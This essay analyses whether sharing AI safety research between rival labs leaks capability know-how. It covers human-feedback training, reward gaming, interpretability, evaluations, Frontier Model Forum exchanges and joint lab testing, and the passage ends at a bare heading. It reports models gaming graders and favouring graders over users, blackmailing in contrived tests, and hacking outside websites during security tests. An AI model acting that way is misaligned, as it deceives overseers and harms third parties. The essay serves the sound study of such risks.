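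In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Applying the method to a model of GPT-3's size took less than 2% of the computing power used in GPT-3's original training. The trained models did slightly worse on some academic tests, though the team recovered most of the loss. So the method mainly made existing abilities easier to use. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released that November and which became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history.

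Safety researchers still disagree about whether they should have predicted this. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that researchers should have, because people prefer smarter models and training a model to satisfy people's preferences will therefore tend to make it smarter. The 2017 paper also presented the method as a way to make AI systems useful on a wider range of tasks. The size of the commercial effect was harder to predict. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview", and its staff later said that the response surprised them.

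Researchers also disagree about whether companies would have adopted human feedback anyway. Christiano argued in a 2023 essay that imitating good answers worked nearly as well as human feedback, and that companies would have adopted human feedback as it became more valuable. Google researchers had shown in 2021 that a model could learn to follow instructions from written examples alone, which supports his first claim. Christiano also argued that holding back human feedback would have hidden how capable the models already were, which could have led to a more sudden jump later. Others reply that ChatGPT's success brought a lot of money and many new competitors into AI, so bringing it forward by even a year may have mattered.

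Christiano is probably right that someone would have built a similar product. But this offers little reassurance to a lab deciding what to tell a competitor, because a lead of a few months can be worth a lot. OpenAI and DeepMind published the method, so every lab could use it. If they had shared it only with each other, it would have given them a lead over outsiders.

### When models game their rewards

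Human feedback also created a new problem, because a model can learn to score highly on the reward model without producing answers people prefer. To measure this, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI used one reward model in 2022 as a stand-in for human judgement and trained weaker reward models to copy it. When they optimized a language model to score highly on the weaker ones, its score from the stand-in rose at first and later fell.

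For the simplest method, in which a model writes many answers and keeps the one that scores best, they found that a short formula fitted the results:

*True quality = d × (a − b × d)*

In this formula, *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual behaviour, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, quality peaks when *d* is 5 and returns to its starting level when *d* is 10. A safety researcher can use the formula to study how models exploit a faulty measure of success, and a lab that only wanted a stronger model could use it to decide when to stop optimising.

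Sharing Alder's repaired grader would leak a technique in the same way, since finding out how a model cheats is often most of the work of making it learn the real task. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, said in January 2025 that it had avoided using a neural network as the grader when training R1-Zero, one of its reasoning models, partly because the model might game such a grader. This shows that knowledge about reward gaming affects basic decisions about how to build a stronger model, although it isn't a documented leak, because DeepSeek reported finding the problem itself.

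Studies that only diagnose the problem give away much less. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, summarises joint work with OpenAI which found that models can increasingly favour their grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. The researchers took versions of the models from different stages of training, gave them invented documents about what the grader and another authority, such as the users, wanted, and checked which side each version took.

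An outsider could copy this test from the published account. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried it on Olmo 3, an open-weight model whose developer also published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect did not appear. The outsider learned how to run a safety test but gained no way to improve a model. Rivals did also learn a little about how OpenAI's models changed during training.

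### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal calculations. If they succeed, they could check whether a model's answers conceal something. They might also learn why the model fails at a task, which would help someone design a better model.

Safety research has contributed to capabilities work at least once. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford were trying to improve an alternative to the standard language model design that needs less computation. It did badly on small exercises based on induction heads, so they built a new component that could do them. A hybrid of their design and the standard one was slightly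 better at predicting text than the standard design alone. Dao later helped create a successor, Mamba, which Nvidia has built into some of its models.

Anthropic's research identified only part of the problem, and the Stanford team still had to invent the solution. That seems typical of interpretability, where researchers may learn from a finding what to fix but not how to fix it. It is also hard to predict how a finding will lead to capability gains, because probably nobody at Anthropic had this alternative design in mind.

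Interpretability can reveal facts about a particular model more directly. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in June 2026, investigated why some unwanted habits persist in Gemini, Google's main model. These included confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test. The team traced both habits largely to the "teacher" model that wrote the examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage at which a model learns to imitate example answers. Removing the suspicious examples often failed, but having a different teacher answer the same requests could work.

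A competitor that read this would learn something about how Google trains Gemini. It would also learn that once a teacher model has a behaviour, whether useful or unwanted, it is fairly easy to pass on to later models. Google chose to publish these details, so it presumably thought they would do little commercial harm.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

To test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, evaluators have to get the best performance they can from it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that the techniques for doing this could be especially sensitive. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' results on many tasks and which some developers now build into their products. The instruction came from academic research on reasoning, so it shows how valuable such a technique can be but is not an example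 of a leak from safety testing.

A good test also gives developers a target. GPQA is a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its creators hoped researchers would use it to study how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Labs soon began quoting GPQA scores to advertise their models' abilities. A test for a dangerous ability could also become a target, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that it would help anyone trying to build a model with that ability to measure their progress.

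For most evaluations, though, sharing results mainly reveals that something is possible. If Alder tells Birch that its unreleased model completed a difficult hacking exercise, Birch learns that models can now do this and roughly how far ahead Alder is. The two labs could reveal less by sharing only the test, not the scores, but then neither would know how dangerous the other's model was.

### Safeguards, monitoring and incident reports

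Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and removing dangerous knowledge from it. They mostly restrict what users can get from a model, so they are unlikely to give it new abilities. There is no well-known case of a safeguard making models more capable in general. A lab that shares this research could reveal a secret about its own model, such as a request that gets past its defences, but this would be more useful to a criminal than to a competitor. A good safeguard can still help a rival commercially by making a risky model safe enough to release.

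Monitoring, or watching for bad behavior by a model in use, is similar. Bucknall and colleagues thought that rivals could cooperate on evaluating monitoring systems with less risk than on evaluating the models themselves. The sensitive information is again specific to each lab, because it concerns what that lab's monitoring would miss.

Incident reports can reveal that a capability is possible even when they leave out the method. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their best models had hacked outside websites during internal security tests. In *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, the newsletter writer Sam (2026) notes that readers took these disclosures as either admissions or publicity stunts, depending on how cynical they were. Some suspected publicity because reporting that a model broke into a website also shows that it is good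 at hacking. Competitors also learned that the models could hack websites, but not how to train such models.

A report that explains the cause of an incident can reveal much more. Bucknall and colleagues say that any standard for incident reports would have to specify who receives what information and how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. They also note that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that never become public. A safety alliance could cover those incidents, but they are also the most likely to involve unreleased models.

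### Measuring the overlap

Ren and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure how closely safety and capability are related. They suspected that developers could present ordinary capability improvements as safety progress, which they call "safetywashing", so they checked whether models that are more capable in general also do better on popular safety tests.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's 12 scores into a single capability score, with the weights that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0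 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed, so the most capable model is the least safe.

| What the safety test measures | Name of test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising models | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
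| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Resisting requests designed to get past safeguards | Three jailbreak tests | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back to them | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. Several safety tests were therefore measuring much the same thing as an ordinary capability test, and Ren and colleagues put about half of the safety tests they examined in this group. The results on human preferences fit the history of training models on human feedback. More capable models did better on tests of moral knowledge but were more inclined to flatter the user, so moral knowledge and moral behavior did not always improve together.

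Small differences in what a safety test measures can greatly change how strongly its scores correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues examined two measures of whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's accuracy. The other measure doesn't reward correct answers, and its correlation was only 0.20. They conclude that researchers can't tell by argument alone whether an area of safety is distinct from capability and have to measure it.

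Even so, these figures are an imperfect guide to whether sharing safety research spreads capabilities, because they measure whether capable models are safer, not whether safety research makes models more capable. Larger models do better on TruthfulQA partly because they know more. A lab can also raise its model's score by training it to stop repeating a popular myth, but this won't make the model better at mathematics. Ren and colleagues accept that comparing methods on a single model can separate the two effects, but they doubt that this solves the problem, since developers under pressure to raise a popular score will do it in whatever way is easiest.

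The choice of models probably makes the overlap look larger than it would be between leading labs. The study covered models ranging from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open-weight models of early 2024. Across that range, bigger models tend to score higher on almost everything. Alder's and Birch's models would be much closer in capability, so differences in how the labs handle safety would affect the rankings more. Many of the 26 models also came from the same few families, so they provide fewer than 26 independent pieces of evidence.

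Ren and colleagues describe a deeper objection from defenders of alignment research, who fear that as models become more powerful, their abilities will carry over to new situations but their good intentions won't. A test of whether people like a model's answers today can't detect that. Ren and colleagues reply that, in that case, the current tests fail to measure what these researchers care about. Both points seem right, which leaves the overlap between safety and capabilities unmeasured for some of the most important safety research. The study also left out interpretability, which had no well-established tests.

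### What newer experiments add

A more direct approach is to apply a safety method to a model and measure how its abilities change. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this for ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They used AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 as researchers. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a target model for about half an hour on a single chip. The agents aimed to raise the model's scores on several safety tests at once without damaging its general capability.

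The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten faults while largely preserving general capability, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This is fairly good evidence that labs can correct many known faults without making a model much more capable. But the agents worked on faults that already had public tests and were told to keep capability steady. A lab free to choose its own methods might prefer one that corrected faults and improved capability too.

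Other experiments suggest that outsiders can reproduce a safety method from even a partial description. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios could make a model more truthful and more willing to accept correction, and also improve its results on other safety tests. OpenAI did not release its training data, but Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, wrote their own and reproduced the main results on a small open-weight OpenAI model with only 100 steps of training. Their results on two other models were much weaker. They suspect that their data weren't good enough for those models, or that the newer models had less room to improve.

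In this case, OpenAI's announcement that the method worked was valuable by itself, though withholding the data may have protected part of its advantage. The leak did little harm because it mainly spread a way to make models behave better. A method that also made models better at programming could spread in the same way.

### Expert judgement about cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues judged that rival states could cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They based this on four risks: a general advance in capabilities, a relative gain for one rival, the exposure of other secrets, and sabotage by a partner.

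Even the easier areas carry some risk. A method for checking how much computing power a lab used doesn't improve its model, but mathematical methods for proving how a system will behave might uncover properties that its developers didn't know about. A dishonest partner might also build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them.

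The main danger with shared protocols, such as rules for managing risk, is political, because governments and companies have often used standards to favour themselves.

In the harder areas, Bucknall and colleagues thought shared infrastructure might add little to capability research because so many tools already exist. They also thought partners would more easily notice a rival's progress on a shared system. They were most concerned about evaluations that involve dangerous abilities or give partners special access to a model. Testing whether a model produces false or biased statements seemed much safer to them.

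These are reasoned expert judgements and are not based on experiments. Bucknall and colleagues don't claim to cover every risk, don't compare the risks with the benefits, and write about states rather than companies. Two of their areas, verification and protocols, concern checking and organising safety work. Labs could therefore follow their advice and still not know whether to share a new training method. The history of human feedback suggests that safety and capabilities research overlap most in training methods.

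### A theory of training written across rival labs

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, is a useful test of how far that overlap extends. Four of its seven authors are from Apollo, and there is one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit safety organisation. They wanted to know why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning, so that developers could deal with the causes of bad behaviour. They introduced a mathematical framework that separates and measures the pressures involved, and tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts, for example, that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what the grader rewards.

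The basic idea resembles natural selection. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that a pattern of thinking becomes more common if it leads to behaviour that training rewards, and that how likely the pattern was to begin with also matters. A trait can also spread by accident. If Alder's model happens to write long comments in the programs that pass its tests, training may make long comments more common even though comments don't affect the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this kind of change in small language models with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Traits become more or less common depending on whether they go along with high or low rewards.

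Someone who only wanted a stronger model could use the same mathematics, because it works for any trait. "Deceives the grader" is a trait, and so is "checks its own calculations". *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how a developer trained a language model, gives a simple version:

*Growth of a behaviour = learning constant × share of attempts that show it × average advantage*

Growth here means the increase in the logarithm of a behaviour's weight after each batch of training. The advantage is how much better attempts that use the behaviour score than the model's other attempts at the same task. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use a decent method with an advantage of 0.5, and 2% use an excellent method with an advantage of 2. The decent method starts out growing two and a half times as fast, because 0.2 × 0.5 is 0.10 while 0.02 × 2 is 0.04. A developer who wants the model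 to end up using the excellent method might first show it more examples of that method.

The Beam developers estimated the learning constant from a single run. Before starting reinforcement learning on other runs, they used it to forecast how much those runs would improve, and they compared forecasts with results across 318 runs. They wanted to predict behaviour relevant to alignment, but they also applied the formula to the reward itself. It implies that a model improves fastest when its attempts at a task vary most in quality, and stops improving when they are all equally good or bad. A capability team could use that to choose training tasks and avoid paying for runs that will soon stall.

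Better knowledge of how training proceeds can save a lot of money. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the improvement in a model's reasoning comes from changes along a single direction in each set of its parameters, and that these changes follow a nearly straight line during training. This makes it possible to estimate where a run will end from its early stages. In tests on 13 models, this method made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. The paper was capabilities research from the start, but it studied the same process as the safety paper.

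So the joint paper also helps capabilities, though probably only modestly. It could help a lab predict and budget its training, but it doesn't supply the tasks, graders or computing power that make a model stronger. Much of the idea was already public. The Beam report and the work on hitchhiking traits came out in November, and ByteDance researchers had published a method in 2025 that discards tasks on which a model's attempts all succeed or all fail. *Physics of RL* used a simplified mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion about varied training.

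Partners and outsiders received the paper at the same time, when it was published. The researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic may also have learned things from each other that aren't in the paper, though nothing public suggests that either company lost a secret. The paper attributes its research agenda and broader judgements to the Apollo authors alone, so it looks more like a collaboration between individuals than an exchange between companies. An alliance that set up many such projects would give tacit knowledge more opportunities to spread.

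### Types of research by likely leak

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the cases above. They apply when a lab shares its findings in enough detail for a partner to use them for safety.

| Type of safety research | What is most likely to leak | Documented example | Overlap with capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Technique | The method behind ChatGPT | High |
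| Repairs for reward gaming | Technique | A formula for when to stop optimising | High |
| Diagnosis of reward gaming | Model secret | How OpenAI's models came to favour their grader | Low |
| Theory of how training changes models | Technique | Forecasts of which runs will improve | Moderate |
| Interpretability | Model secret, occasionally a technique | Gemini's teacher model; tests based on induction heads | Low to moderate |
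| Evaluations of dangerous abilities | Proof of possibility, sometimes a technique | GPQA became a target for developers | Moderate |
| Safeguards against misuse | Model secret | No well-known case of a general gain in capability | Low |
| Monitoring | Model secret | No well-known case | Low |
| Incident reports | Proof of possibility | Models that hacked outside websites | Low, unless the report explains the cause |
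| Verification and shared protocols | Model secret, mainly during inspections | No well-known case | Low |

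## What do AI labs share with each other now, and what do they withhold?

The leading AI labs mostly share warnings, such as newly discovered ways to get past a model's safeguards. Two of them have tested each other's public models, and three are planning a joint body to set safety standards. The labs seem to share very little through these formal arrangements about how they train their models.

Nobody has publicly documented a leak of capability knowledge through any of these arrangements. This is only mildly reassuring, because the largest exchange is confidential.

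### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation, in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Amazon and Meta joined later. According to Lawfare, Elon Musk's xAI is the only major frontier lab outside the Forum, which has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

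In March 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about dangers specific to frontier AI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. The last column of this table is a judgement about what each category could reveal.

| Category | The Forum's examples | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
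| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks; corrupted training data | Where a model's defences fail, and perhaps how the lab repaired them |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods and the signs of an attack | Something about the lab's security, but little about its models |
| Capabilities of concern | Helping to make weapons; hacking; acting autonomously | What an unreleased model can do |

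The third category is the most sensitive, and the Forum has described it in two ways. The announcement first says that members will share information about "capability advances", which could mean any improvement to a model. It later refers to "capabilities of concern", which it defines as abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The Forum's current description of the agreement, *FMF Information Sharing*, uses only the second phrase. The original announcement used both, so the Forum probably simplified its wording rather than narrowing the agreement.

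Even the narrower phrase covers abilities that customers pay for. A model that can break into a computer network by itself is probably also good at programming and at long tasks.

The agreement also limits what members can do with the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, including detecting attacks, strengthening safeguards and testing models for dangerous behaviour. Most of these would do little to make a model more powerful. But one of them, "safe development of models", lets a lab correct a known safety gap by changing how it trains a model, for example by generating artificial training data.

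Suppose Alder reported a flaw that let a model fool its grader, and explained the fix. Birch could then fix its own training, apparently within the rules, which would also improve its programming assistant. Alder would find it hard to call this a breach, since Birch had used the information for safety. The agreement clearly allows members to warn each other about the flaw, but it is less clear whether they would normally share the fix.

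The Forum argues that a narrow scope makes the exchange more useful because it can bring together the teams that work directly on each risk. But if the same engineers also help train commercial models, the information reaches the people whom an internal wall would exclude.

### What members have exchanged so far

In February 2026, nearly a year into the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, requests about subjects such as biology or computer security that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose.

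The Forum credits the exchange with making members' models safer, but it doesn't say how many items members shared or describe any of the improvements. It also has an obvious interest in presenting its work well. The progress report is decent evidence that the exchange is active, but it only weakly supports conclusions about how much difference the exchange makes.

Some of the earliest exchanges covered work the labs had already published. The Forum briefed researchers at other member companies on jailbreaks Anthropic had disclosed and on OpenAI's reports about people who misused its models. Because rivals could already read this work, the briefings could spread very little new information, though they may have helped the right people notice the work sooner.

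If most of the material is still of this kind, the risk of a capability leak is low. The test datasets are the most likely exception, since developers could also use them as targets for improving their models.

The Forum has not published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone checks for misuse of shared information, whether a member that misuses it faces a penalty, or how much a member must contribute to keep receiving what the others share. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has described those arrangements only in general terms.

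For now, at least on paper, only Forum members take part in the exchange. The Forum intends to try sharing with companies that aren't members, starting with other frontier developers, and is considering exchanges with governments. It also wants to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish. Each new recipient would help warnings reach more of the people who need them, but would also add another place where information could leak.

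The Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government after a serious event. It thinks near-misses and other early warnings usually belong in the voluntary exchange. It also advises against rules that would require companies to report incidents if they join the exchange, because companies would then share less. American pilots were similarly reluctant to report their mistakes to the aviation regulator.

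### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results simultaneously that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company gave the other access through its ordinary developer API and relaxed some external safeguards that would have interrupted the tests. Neither needed to hand over its models' parameters or training data.

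Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the companies simulated situations involving misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. None of the models appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

VentureBeat describes o4-mini more favourably, listing it with o3 and Claude 4 among the models that resisted jailbreaks. The two accounts are compatible, since a model can resist jailbreaks and still comply with a plain request. OpenAI also found that the companies' models handled uncertainty differently. In one set of tests, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more of them but made more mistakes.

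These results were useful to both companies and revealed fairly little. A paying customer could have discovered most of them, but not how the models behaved with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic might have guessed from the results that OpenAI trained its models to attempt more answers, but not how OpenAI did it. The companies also published their findings, so other labs learned almost as much as the two partners.

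Testing only public models also limited the safety benefit. OpenAI released GPT-5 about three weeks before the results came out, so part of the results covered models it was already replacing.

A dispute that August showed how closely safety testing can resemble commercial research. Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of use, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. According to Wired, OpenAI staff had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with their own models on programming, writing and safety. OpenAI replied that such comparisons were standard in the industry. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, told TechCrunch that the dispute was unrelated to the joint tests.

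Nothing public contradicts Zaremba, and Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so the episode is not a documented leak from the safety exchange. It is relevant because both kinds of work used the same kind of access, and sometimes perhaps the same questions. Anthropic's terms separate them by purpose, which is hard to establish from outside. An interface does let the model's owner keep a record of what its competitor asked, which is an advantage over a joint laboratory.

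### Cooperation against copying

In 2026 the labs also began sharing information about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the same abilities. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for this purpose, and said it was passing technical signs of the activity to other labs and to cloud providers. In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing such information through the Frontier Model Forum.

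Someone trying to copy AI models can spread requests over many accounts and several companies, so each company may see only part of the pattern. Suppose one company, Alder, notices 300 new accounts that ask similar programming questions at the same hours and pay in similar ways. It can send a description of the pattern to another company, Birch, which can then search its own records for matching accounts. Birch learns very little about Alder's model from the description, although it might learn which of the model's abilities the copier wants to steal.

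In this exchange, the partners cooperate to close a route by which capabilities already reach labs outside the alliance. If they succeed, the alliance reduces the overall spread of capabilities, even if its members occasionally learn something from each other.

The labs have a safety argument for this, because a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. They also have a commercial motive, since copying lets a competitor offer similar abilities without paying the full cost of development. Some American lawmakers treat the subject as a security matter. Claims Journal reports that a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about Chinese attempts to extract their data, as well as about biological threats and loss of control over AI, without breaching antitrust law.

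### The collaboration of September 2026

The cooperation with Anthropic and Google DeepMind that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 is meant to go beyond these exchanges. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, compared it to airlines helping each other with safety. Public accounts of the work mostly concern common standards and don't describe any exchange of research results.

The idea for a standards body came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July he called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release, The Straits Times reports. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need expert staff and a lot of computing power. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began discussing it before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's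 chief executive, published an essay on 12 September urging AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that they modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. The authority would begin without government oversight, and nobody has explained how it would enforce its rules.

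The fullest public description of the authority's planned work is by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The authority would:

- support independent testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
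- certify auditors and auditing organisations.

Writing these rules should reveal little, since the labs can agree on what a test must cover without showing each other their models. The risk would rise if the authority ran tests itself, because it would then hold secrets about all three labs, including abilities that none had announced. The working group is still debating whether the authority should run tests. A US government centre already tests frontier models, but some of the group's members think it has too few resources to do everything needed.

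Much would then depend on who it hired and where they worked next. The working group has discussed possible leaders from outside the three companies, including Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group hadn't approached everyone on its list.

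Membership is also unsettled. The authority would set benchmarks to decide which models need evaluation. Its first round probably wouldn't cover Meta or most developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

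If this plan goes ahead, Meta will belong to the Frontier Model Forum with the three labs but not to their new authority. The labs would have to keep track of which findings were shared in which group. A researcher who attended both could easily forget, and a warning first raised in the authority might reach Meta through the Forum. It would be good for Meta to get the warning, but the lab would be less pleased if details of an unreleased model came with it.

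By early December the companies had not announced the authority's launch, though the early-2027 target reported by The Information had not yet passed. Some people doubt it would achieve much. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up another organisation.

### Do labs hoard safety research?

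Some safety researchers suspect that labs also withhold safety results for commercial reasons. A lab may want to sell its models as the most reliable, or avoid publishing a method that would help a rival's product. It may also fear bad publicity. When Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, much of the news coverage focused on Claude, though Anthropic soon found that several other companies' models did the same.

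Labs appear to have become more secretive about research in general. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Former staff said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival models. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work remained unpublished.

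This evidence doesn't show that labs hoard safety findings. The reported delay applies to strategically important research of any kind, and French-Owen did not blame commercial motives for the unpublished safety work. Writing a paper takes weeks that a researcher could spend on the next problem, and many internal results are too minor to justify that time. Labs may also withhold a finding, such as a reliable jailbreak, because publishing it would be dangerous. It is very hard for outsiders to tell that kind of caution from hoarding.

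Research on self-driving cars offers more direct evidence of the motive. In 2025, Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of self-driving car companies about why the companies rarely share data on crashes and near-crashes. The employees regarded safety knowledge as private and as a competitive edge for their company. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this view is, but the comparison with AI is fairly close because these companies, like frontier labs, design the technology they operate. Much of their competition is also over whose product is safe enough to use.

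A confidential exchange could reduce hoarding, because a lab might tell its competitors something it wouldn't tell the public. The Forum's agreement helps labs share warnings, but a new method for training honest models doesn't clearly fit any of its three categories unless it repairs a known flaw. This gap limits the risk of leaking capabilities, since safety and capabilities overlap most in training methods. It also leaves labs without a comparable channel for privately sharing some of their most important safety research.

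### Evidence that only an evaluator sees

Labs sometimes show an independent evaluator what they won't show each other. METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses the abilities and risks of advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, and METR's published review discussed what Anthropic had removed from the public version. Readers could learn whether an outsider thought the removed parts mattered without learning what they contained.

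This check is not always available. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 drew on internal tests of how well its models do AI research, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how its staff use the models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence. METR had seen some of it through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

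On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and correct dangerous faults. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could speed up other developers.

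Anthropic evidently believed that evidence gathered to assess a risk would also help its competitors move faster. That is plausible, because a record of which research tasks AI agents do well, and how much time they save, could help another lab decide where to use its own agents. However, the same redactions would also protect Anthropic's lead, and the public can't tell how much each consideration mattered. Readers at least know from METR's account that the strongest evidence is missing.

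The arrangement also means that knowledge could pass between rivals through METR. It has investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, so it has probably seen confidential material from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that it has passed any on. The redactions could protect only the details, since any competitor could learn from METR's estimate that using AI to speed up AI research was working at Anthropic.

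## How much would a leak from safety sharing add to the ways capabilities already spread?

Capabilities already spread between AI labs in ways unrelated to safety research. Engineers read rivals' papers and change employers, developers copy each other's models, and competing teams often reach the same idea separately. Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services.

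A leak from a safety alliance adds to the existing spread of capabilities only if it gives a rival the information sooner than other routes would. For a single technique, the difference is probably a few months at most, though it could be larger for methods that labs guard closely.

### Papers and open-weight models

A published paper can spread a method quickly. DeepSeek published a paper on R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the central effect in a small model playing a number game, for about $30. Reproducing R1 itself was much harder, because DeepSeek hadn't released its training data or code.

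Open-weight releases spread abilities more than the methods used to build them. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes them from open-source releases, which also include the training data and code. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use and modify it immediately, but has to work out how its developer made it. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models lists four releases between February and August 2026, all from Chinese labs. These releases help weaker developers most, since the leading labs already have better models.

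### Staff who change employer

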